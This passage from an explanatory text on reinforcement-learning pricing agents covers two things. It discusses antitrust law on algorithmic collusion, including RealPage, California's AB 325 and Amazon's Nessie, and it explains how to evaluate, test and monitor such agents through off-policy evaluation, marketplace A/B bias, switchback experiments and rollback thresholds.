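The law could instead adopt economists' definition of collusion, which depends on reward and punishment rather than an agreement, a proposal that Johnson and colleagues attribute to Harrington (2018). Courts would find this definition hard to apply, since even researchers with full control of the agents disagree about whether the agents punish undercutting.

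### Shared software and the RealPage settlement

The law can more easily deal with competing firms that use the same pricing program, because each has a contract with the supplier. The program can also get information from one client that the client's rivals could never observe. If it maximises its clients' combined profit, it sets the prices that a single owner of all their products would set.

RealPage supplies software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used competing landlords' confidential data to set rents, and that some of its features limited price cuts. The department's announcement of a settlement in the case doesn't describe the software as reinforcement learning.

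The two sides proposed the settlement in November 2025. According to the Justice Department, RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data when its software calculates rents. It may still train its models on such data once they are 12 months old, but the models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) involves no trial and no admission of wrongdoing.

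A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). Because the case was settled, it sets no precedent on whether the original software was illegal. North Carolina's own case remained active afterwards, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In October 2026, a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements with renters who had accused dozens of landlords of fixing rents through the software (Monterose, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, 2026).

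Using the same pricing software as a rival isn't enough to break US federal law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same software. The guests who sued did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

### California's AB 325

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers shared pricing software in any industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term (quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke). The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that this includes publicly available competitor data.

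The California Legislature's *AB 325* bans using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans coercing someone into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. The law does not affect a firm's own pricing tools, according to a statement quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss. The kettle seller could therefore train its own agent on rivals' posted prices without falling under this law, provided nobody else used the agent.

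AB 325's biggest practical change may be to what a complaint must include. In federal court, a complaint generally has to include facts that exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently (Morgan Lewis, 2025). Under AB 325, the facts only have to make a conspiracy plausible. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith conclude in *AB 325 and SB 763* that the law prohibits the same conduct as before but makes it easier to bring a case. This could matter a lot for pricing software, since buyers who sue usually can't see how the software works until the case is under way.

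### Laws that don't depend on an agreement

Consumer law can apply to a single seller. New York requires a business that uses a person's data to set that person's price by algorithm to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law doesn't limit the price. A federal judge dismissed a retail association's challenge in October 2025, and the requirement took effect the following month. The kettle seller's agent would need no notice because its state contains nothing about individual shoppers, but it would need one if the seller added each visitor's purchase history to that state.

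Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine firms for breaking consumer law without first going to court. A pricing agent could expose its owner to such a fine if, for example, it advertised a discount from a price the shop had never really charged.

US law also prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which don't have to involve an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on this prohibition in its claim about Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm at Amazon. The FTC alleges that Nessie identified products for which other online shops would match a price increase by Amazon, raised those prices, and kept them high once the others had followed. It alleges that this brought Amazon more than $1 billion. Amazon disputes this, saying that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from making prices unsustainably low and that the company stopped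 using the program years ago.

In 2024 the judge allowed the federal claims in the FTC's case to proceed, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027. If the FTC wins on its Nessie claim, a firm could be liable for designing a program to exploit how its rivals respond, even if those rivals agreed to nothing. The complaint does not describe Nessie as reinforcement learning. An agent trained by trial and error might find the same strategy without anyone designing it, and the case may not settle whether the firm would then be liable.

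### How far liability should reach

The argument for prohibiting more than agreements is that buyers pay the same whether sellers agreed on a price or their agents learned it. A firm also chooses its agent's reward, training and learning rate, and it keeps the profit. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, sellers could benefit from deliberately releasing agents that cooperated. If only agreements are illegal, a firm that makes such a choice on its own faces little legal risk.

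Supporters of wider liability also object to rules that depend on whether the data is confidential. After the RealPage settlement, the critic Hepner told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The collusion experiments give this some support, since their agents kept prices high using only posted prices and their own profits. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of AB 325 that would have prohibited distributing a common pricing algorithm to two or more users with the intent that they use it to price similar products. The committee argued that algorithmic price-fixing is even harder to detect and prove than the traditional kind.

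One objection to penalising pricing agents for high prices is that it is hard to know what a fair price would have been. Researchers can calculate the competitive price in a simulation because they set the costs and the demand formula. A court would have to estimate costs and demand, and a price that looks too high could reflect a shortage, an expensive supplier or an agent that learned badly. A firm would also need to know what to do differently. An agent that ignored rivals' prices might avoid suspicion, but it would fail to match their price cuts.

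Coordination between agents may not always hurt buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), simulated sellers used reinforcement learning to choose both prices and advertising bids. The agents learned to keep their bids low, which reduced the cost of each sale. When enough shoppers found searching difficult, prices ended up below the competitive level. A law that punished all learned coordination would also punish coordination that lowers prices. However, the result depends on how shoppers search, and it isn't a reason to permit coordination that only raises prices.

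Liability for high prices alone would be hard to apply fairly with current tests. Liability for particular design choices is more practical because a court can examine a contract, a data feed or a reward function without working out the competitive price. But it would not cover two sellers that each train an ordinary agent on their own profit and end up with high prices, as in the well-known experiments.

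### What this means for a designer

The clearest legal risk is confidential data from competitors. An agent whose state includes a rival's unpublished prices, stock or bookings can respond to what an independent seller couldn't know. The risk applies to training data as well as live inputs, and *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the settlement sets separate limits for each. Those limits bind RealPage, so another company can't assume that data are safe once they are 12 months old, but they show what the Justice Department was prepared to accept.

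The line between public and confidential information isn't always obvious. Under a later settlement in the same case, filed in July 2026 and covering the property manager Willow Bridge, information doesn't become confidential merely because a third party charges a subscription for it (Justice Department, 2026). A designer should therefore record where each input came from and who else could have obtained it.

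A company that buys a pricing agent should ask whether the supplier also serves its competitors, whether the supplier trains one model on all its clients' data, and whose profit the model is trained to increase. The company should be free to reject recommended prices, and should sometimes do so. It can avoid most of these questions by building its own agent from public prices and its own sales data.

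The choice of reward can also create legal risk. Rewarding an agent with its owner's profit serves an ordinary commercial purpose, but rewarding it with the combined profit of competing sellers, as in the rail experiments, is much riskier. RealPage had to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, so a penalty for undercutting a rival, like the hotel agent's, would also be hard to defend, even if the designer added it only to stabilise training.

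If someone challenges a price, the owner will need to show how it arose. Useful records include the state the agent observed, the price it chose, any change a person made, and the versions of the policy and reward in use. The designer should also record why they added each term to the reward, since a court may interpret an unexplained penalty for low prices in the least favourable way.

A saved copy of the policy is more informative than a log, because an expert can feed the agent the same stock and demand with a different rival price and see what it would have charged. If the kettle seller's agent charged £28 because only three kettles were left, it should still charge about £28 when the rival's price falls. If the agent instead cuts its price to £22 for a week and then returns to £28, the seller also has to explain why it reacted to the rival.

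## Testing an agent before launch and watching it afterwards

Feeding different situations to a saved policy shows what the agent would charge, but not how buyers would respond. Before launching the agent everywhere, a company can study buyers' responses using past records, then a simulator, and then a limited live trial. A bad agent does more damage at each successive stage, so it is better to catch faults early.

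### Scoring a new policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation uses data recorded under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. For example, a shop might have records of 100 days, half of them busy and half slow.

| | Busy days | Slow days |
|---|---|---|
| Days at £10 | 45 | 5 |
| Days at £8 | 5 | 45 |
| Revenue per visitor at £10 | £1.00 | £0.40 |
| Revenue per visitor at £8 | £1.10 | £0.50 |

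A price of £8 brings in 10 pence more per visitor on both kinds of day. The simplest way to score each price is to average the days on which managers charged it:

£10: (45 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.40) / 50 = 0.94

£8: (5 × 1.10 + 45 × 0.50) / 50 = 0.56

In the mug seller's pooled records, the worse price looks better because managers mostly charged it on busy days. Tmall's scoring rule also averaged over pooled records. Liu and colleagues applied it to one day's records for more than 40,000 products, so any such distortion would have come from differences between products. If managers kept prices high on popular products, for example, a policy that favoured high prices would have scored too well.

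The remedy is to give each day a weight, which is large if managers rarely charged that price in that situation:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ π(a | s) / μ(a | s) ] × r, summed over all n days

Here r is the day's reward, π(a | s) is the new policy's probability of charging the recorded price a in state s, and μ(a | s) is the probability that the managers would charge it. For a policy that always charges £8, the weight is 1 / 0.1 = 10 on the five busy days at £8, 1 / 0.9 on the 45 slow days at £8, and zero on all days at £10. The estimates become

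£10: (45 × 1.00 / 0.9 + 5 × 0.40 / 0.1) / 100 = 0.70

£8: (5 × 1.10 / 0.1 + 45 × 0.50 / 0.9) / 100 = 0.80

These are the correct averages for charging one price on all 100 days. The managers' mix of prices earned 0.75, so always charging £8 would have earned about 7 per cent more.

### When weighting fails

Weighting can't evaluate a price that nobody has tried. If managers had never charged £8 on a busy day, the formula would add nothing for busy days and score £8 at 0.25, and the shop couldn't tell from that score that half the evidence was missing.

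The method also needs the right probabilities. Suppose nobody recorded which days were busy. Managers charged each price on 50 days out of 100, so every weight would be 2, and the formula would return the original wrong answers of 0.94 and 0.56. Omitting anything else that managers respond to has the same effect.

Rare prices make the estimate noisy even when the probabilities are right. If revenue per visitor had been £1 higher by luck on one of the five busy days at £8, the estimate for £8 would have risen by 10 pence, as much as the true difference between the prices. The same luck on a slow day at £8 would have added about a penny. Companies often cap the weights to limit this noise, but the cap adds some bias. Rawat reports that when YouTube loosened its cap, one of its live measures worsened by 0.5 per cent.

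A company can avoid the problem of unknown probabilities by recording them from the start. YouTube stores the probability of every recommendation it shows. If a pricing rule always charges the same price in the same situation, there are no useful probabilities to record, so the company needs to add small random variations to its prices, as Meta did with its bids.

Doubly robust estimation also reduces noise. It predicts the reward with a model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. Suppose a model predicts that £8 will bring in £1.00 per visitor on busy days and £0.50 on slow ones, for an average of £0.75. The prediction is £0.10 too low on the five busy days at £8. Weighting those errors by 10 adds £0.05 to the average, which gives the correct £0.80. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right, but not necessarily if both are wrong.

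### When today's price changes tomorrow's customers

In the shop example, one day's price doesn't affect the next day. When it does, the evaluator has to weight each whole sequence by multiplying the weights of its decisions. If each recorded price had a 50% chance of matching a fixed policy, only one in 1,024 ten-day sequences would match it every day.

Rawat simulated a shop that offers each customer a discount of up to 25 per cent. Customers come to expect the average discount the shop has offered so far, which makes it harder to charge full price later. The task was to rank six policies using 500 recorded sequences of 40 customers each. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

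| How the shop set discounts in the records | Learned value function | Doubly robust | Weighting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| One past policy, with some random variation | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| Seven past policies, with some random variation | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The random records covered every discount, with equal chances in every situation, but they didn't cover the situations that the best policy would create. A shop that picks discounts at random always ends up with customers who expect a middling discount. The best policy never offered one, and it would have spent three-quarters of its time with customers who expected a smaller discount than those in 99 per cent of the recorded situations. When weighting alone was used to score a fixed policy, the 500 random sequences typically gave only about as much information as 1.5 sequences.

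Records from seven past policies worked better because each policy had led customers to expect something different. Four of the six candidates also closely resembled one of those seven, which made them easier to score than a new policy would be. A company can build such records by running each pricing rule for weeks at a time and keeping the data when it changes the rule. Even then, a good score on past records is not enough to justify a launch without further testing.

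### What simulators and shadow tests can catch

A simulator can create situations that the records lack. The tester can halve a rival's price, empty the warehouse or cut off a data feed, and see whether the agent does something absurd. As DiDi's dispatch tests showed, simulators are better for finding faults than for predicting the size of a gain.

Such tests should include market conditions that differ from those in training. Zhu and Chang compared their repaired hotel agent with a version that couldn't see the rival's past prices. That version earned about 0.4 less per available room in the original market and 1.4 less in a market with high demand. A test under ordinary demand would have missed most of that weakness. Zhu and Chang also caution that stable prices between two agents that have stopped learning don't show what would happen if both kept learning.

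The next step can be a shadow test, in which the new agent receives live data and records its decisions while the old policy stays in control. This can reveal missing inputs, slow responses and prices far from current ones. Azagirre and colleagues admit that an early version of Lyft's dispatch system overlooked some complexities of the market and recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases. A shadow test can expose such errors without harming anyone, but it can't show how riders would respond to better matches, because the old policy still makes every match.

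### Why A/B tests mislead in a shared market

An ordinary A/B test gives the new policy to a random half of users and compares the halves, but in a marketplace the two halves usually compete for the same drivers, rooms or customers.

Suppose a city has 100 free drivers and 120 ride requests, split into two groups of 60. Normally each group gets about 50 rides. A test applies a new dispatch policy to one group, and the policy happens to assign drivers to that group first, so it gets 60 rides and the other gets 40. The test shows a gain of 50 per cent, although the city still has 100 rides in total. If the platform launches the policy for everyone, the gain disappears, because there is no second group to take drivers from.

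Bright, Delarue and Lobel (2022), in *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices*, prove that this kind of test overstates the benefit of a change in large markets where a platform matches supply with demand. Their main condition is that the change pushes demand in the same direction for every type of user. They also offer a correction based on the shadow price of a request, which is how much the total value of all matches would rise if one more such request arrived.

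For example, suppose 100 drivers serve two groups of riders that each make 60 requests, and a pricing agent's discount raises one group's requests to 75. Every driver was already busy, so the discount adds no rides. But if the platform assigns drivers to requests at random, the groups get about 56 and 44 rides, and the discount seems to raise rides by 25 per cent. The shadow-price method corrects this estimate to zero, because an extra request that adds no rides has a shadow price of zero. In a simulation with New York taxi data, the method came close to the true effect. It requires the matching rule to stay the same, so it suits a test of prices or coupons but not of a new dispatch agent.

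Choosing what to randomise can also reduce the bias. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari and Li, 2020) compares tests that randomise customers with tests that randomise listings, such as holiday flats. Randomising guests gives an unbiased result when there are far more flats than guests, because one guest's booking leaves plenty for everyone else. If there are far more guests than flats, a flat that attracts more guests still leaves plenty for its neighbours, so randomising flats is the better choice. Most markets fall in between, where both tests are biased. Adjusting the share of users who get the new policy doesn't fully solve this. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (Johari, 2021) finds that the share with the least bias can make the estimate noisier.

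A platform can also randomise guests and flats at the same time, then measure results separately for treated guests viewing treated flats, untreated guests viewing untreated flats, and the mixed pairs. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) proves that, for small effects, its method of combining these results understates the true effect, while an earlier method overstates it. Calculating both would give a platform a range for the true effect, if its market behaves like the one in the model.

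### Switching the whole market back and forth

Switchback experiments, such as those at Lyft and DiDi, avoid competition between test groups by switching everyone between the old and new policies in successive blocks of time. But each policy starts with the market conditions the other left behind, an effect called carry-over. For example, if the new dispatcher has moved drivers to the right places by six o'clock, the old one benefits from that at half past six.

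In an invented example, a new dispatch policy raises completed trips by 4 an hour once the market has settled. The gain builds steadily over two hours after a switch to the new policy and fades over two hours after a switch back. The table shows what a platform would measure over two weeks if it strictly alternated between the old and new policies.

| Block length | Blocks in two weeks | Measured gain per hour | Data left after dropping two hours per block |
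|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 112 | 1.3 | 33% |
| 6 hours | 56 | 2.7 | 67% |
| 12 hours | 28 | 3.3 | 83% |

With three-hour blocks, the platform would measure only a third of the true gain. Dropping the first two hours of every block recovers the full gain of 4 but discards two-thirds of the data. Longer blocks lose a smaller share of the data, but there are fewer of them, so one rainy evening or football match can distort the result more.

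Lyft discarded data from just before and after each switch between policies. Azagirre and colleagues concluded that blocks had to be longer than four hours to measure a settled market. This is unusually long for Lyft and slowed its tests. To balance out daily and weekly patterns, Lyft randomly assigned a policy to one block, gave the next block the other policy, and swapped the two the following week. It did this separately in each region.

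### How to choose the blocks

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) derives the schedule that gives the most precise estimate in the worst case. The platform flips a fair coin about once per carry-over period, so every two hours if carry-over lasts two hours, and makes the first and last blocks twice as long as the others.

Such short blocks work because the coin flips often assign the same policy to two blocks in a row. The analysis uses a typical two-hour block only if the block before it used the same policy, so its results are free of carry-over from the other policy. Two consecutive blocks both use a given policy a quarter of the time, so the results included get a weight of 4, just as rare prices get large weights in off-policy evaluation.

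Random assignment also keeps the new policy from running at the same hours every day. Strict alternation would cause this because a day has eight three-hour blocks, an even number. If those hours included the evening rush, the platform could mistake the effect of the rush for an effect of the policy. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) points out that even with random assignment, any fixed block length leaves a regular pattern, which could coincide with shift changes or other experiments. It recommends also randomising the block lengths.

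A switchback also provides less information than its number of requests suggests. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a test of two fares on 20,000 ride requests, divided into 20 blocks of 1,000. The platform flips a coin for each block, so it has 20 independent assignments rather than 20,000.

Long carry-over reduces this number further. If it lasts 200 requests, the platform can drop the first 200 of each block and keep all 20 assignments. If it lasts 1,500, the analyst has to join the blocks into ten pairs and use only the pairs in which both blocks got the same fare. On average, that leaves five pairs with 500 usable requests in each. Five coin flips have only 32 possible outcomes, so in a test for effects in either direction, even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in 16, which falls short of the usual standard of one in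 20 however large the effect.

Liu and Zhong's test for how long carry-over lasts starts with a short duration and tries longer ones until one is consistent with the data. The result is a minimum, because a small experiment may not detect carry-over that lasts longer. Another of their tests checks whether people react to a policy before it starts. For example, a rider might wait for a cheaper fare that the platform has announced for six o'clock.

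Switchbacks are a poor choice when people need time to get used to a change. Bright and colleagues give the example of a new app design that confuses users at first. Users would have to readjust after every switch. Switchbacks also can't show, at any practical block length, whether a driver will quit in three months. To measure that, the platform has to leave the new policy running in some cities and compare them with similar cities that keep the old one.

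### What to watch after launch

Some failures appear only after a trial has ended, or when the market changes. A company should therefore keep a few products or cities under the old policy after launch, so that it can tell whether the agent or the market caused poor results. Alibaba could no longer make this comparison once its inventory agent managed nearly all its products. In ride-hailing, whole cities make better controls than groups of drivers because drivers in the same city affect each other's results, which is also why A/B tests mislead.

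The table lists patterns to look for when comparing the agent's reward and other results with those of the control group. The failures described in earlier sections can produce these patterns, but each can also have a harmless cause.

| What changes | Likely failure | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, but repeat purchases or drivers' hours fall | The reward is faulty | Which decisions earn reward and drive people away |
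| Reward falls | The agent learned badly, or the market has changed since training | Whether the old policy would earn more today |
| Prices bunch at one value or at a limit | The agent ignores its situation, or the limit is in the wrong place | Prices at high and low stock |
| Average fare and cancellations both rise | The agent neglects cheap or distant trips | Waiting times by destination |
| Margins rise and rivals raise prices too, though costs are steady | Competition has weakened | How the agent responds to a rival's price cut |
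| The agent and a rival keep undercutting each other | A price war | Whether a price floor would stop it |
| Complaints come mainly from one area or group | The reward leaves out that group's interests | Prices and service for that group |

Averages can hide several of these patterns. In a simulated advertising auction, Zhu and Chang trained an agent to copy an expert's most likely bid. The agent earned 0.475 per step, almost as much as the expert's 0.482, but it placed 60 per cent of its bids at the middle of five levels, compared with 43 per cent for the expert. An agent that concentrates its bids in this way is less able to adapt when conditions change.

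Breaking the results down by situation helps too. The hotel agent that couldn't see its rival's past prices matched the rival's mix of prices well overall, but its mismatch was nearly three times as large early in the booking period when it had few rooms left. That is when a hotel can lose the most by selling too cheaply.

The company should record what buyers paid in total and how many people looked but left without buying. It should also record drivers' hourly earnings after costs and how widely those earnings vary. Collecting such figures quickly can be difficult. According to Rawat, DiDi didn't deploy one proposed addition to its dispatch system at scale because its infrastructure had no simple way to report market-wide performance in real time.

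### When to go back to the old policy

Some faults should trigger an immediate return to the old policy. A price below cost that nobody approved, a missing data feed or an order for ten times the usual stock can do serious damage before anyone investigates. Software can detect these cases and switch policies without waiting for a person. DeepMind's controller for cooling buildings similarly hands control back to the existing system whenever it finds no safe action.

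Gradual declines are harder to judge because results vary by chance. Suppose a shop's profit averages £120 a day with a standard deviation of £30, and one day's result doesn't affect the next. Profit will fall below £90 about one day in six even if nothing is wrong, so a shop that dropped its agent after one such day would do so within a week or so. The seven-day average has a standard deviation of about £11 and falls below £97 by chance about one week a year. If the agent's true average dropped to £90, a shop that checked each week whether the average was below £97 would notice in the first week about three times in four.

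The company should choose these thresholds before launch, when nobody is tempted to explain away a bad result. It should also compare the agent with the control group. If profit falls by the same amount in both, the old policy would probably do no better. Repeat purchases, cancellations and driver earnings need their own thresholds, because a faulty reward may be at a record high even when the company needs to stop the agent.

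Returning to the old policy doesn't restore the old market straight away. The old policy takes over the stock, driver positions and customer expectations the agent left behind, so the first results after the switch partly reflect the agent's decisions. The old policy may also be out of date if it hasn't run for a year, which is another reason to keep using it in the control group.

A retrained agent is a new policy, even if the company has changed only the data. It should go through the same tests, starting with the past records. Those records now include the previous agent's decisions. If the company stored the probability that agent gave each decision, it can use the records to score the new agent before any customer sees the new prices.
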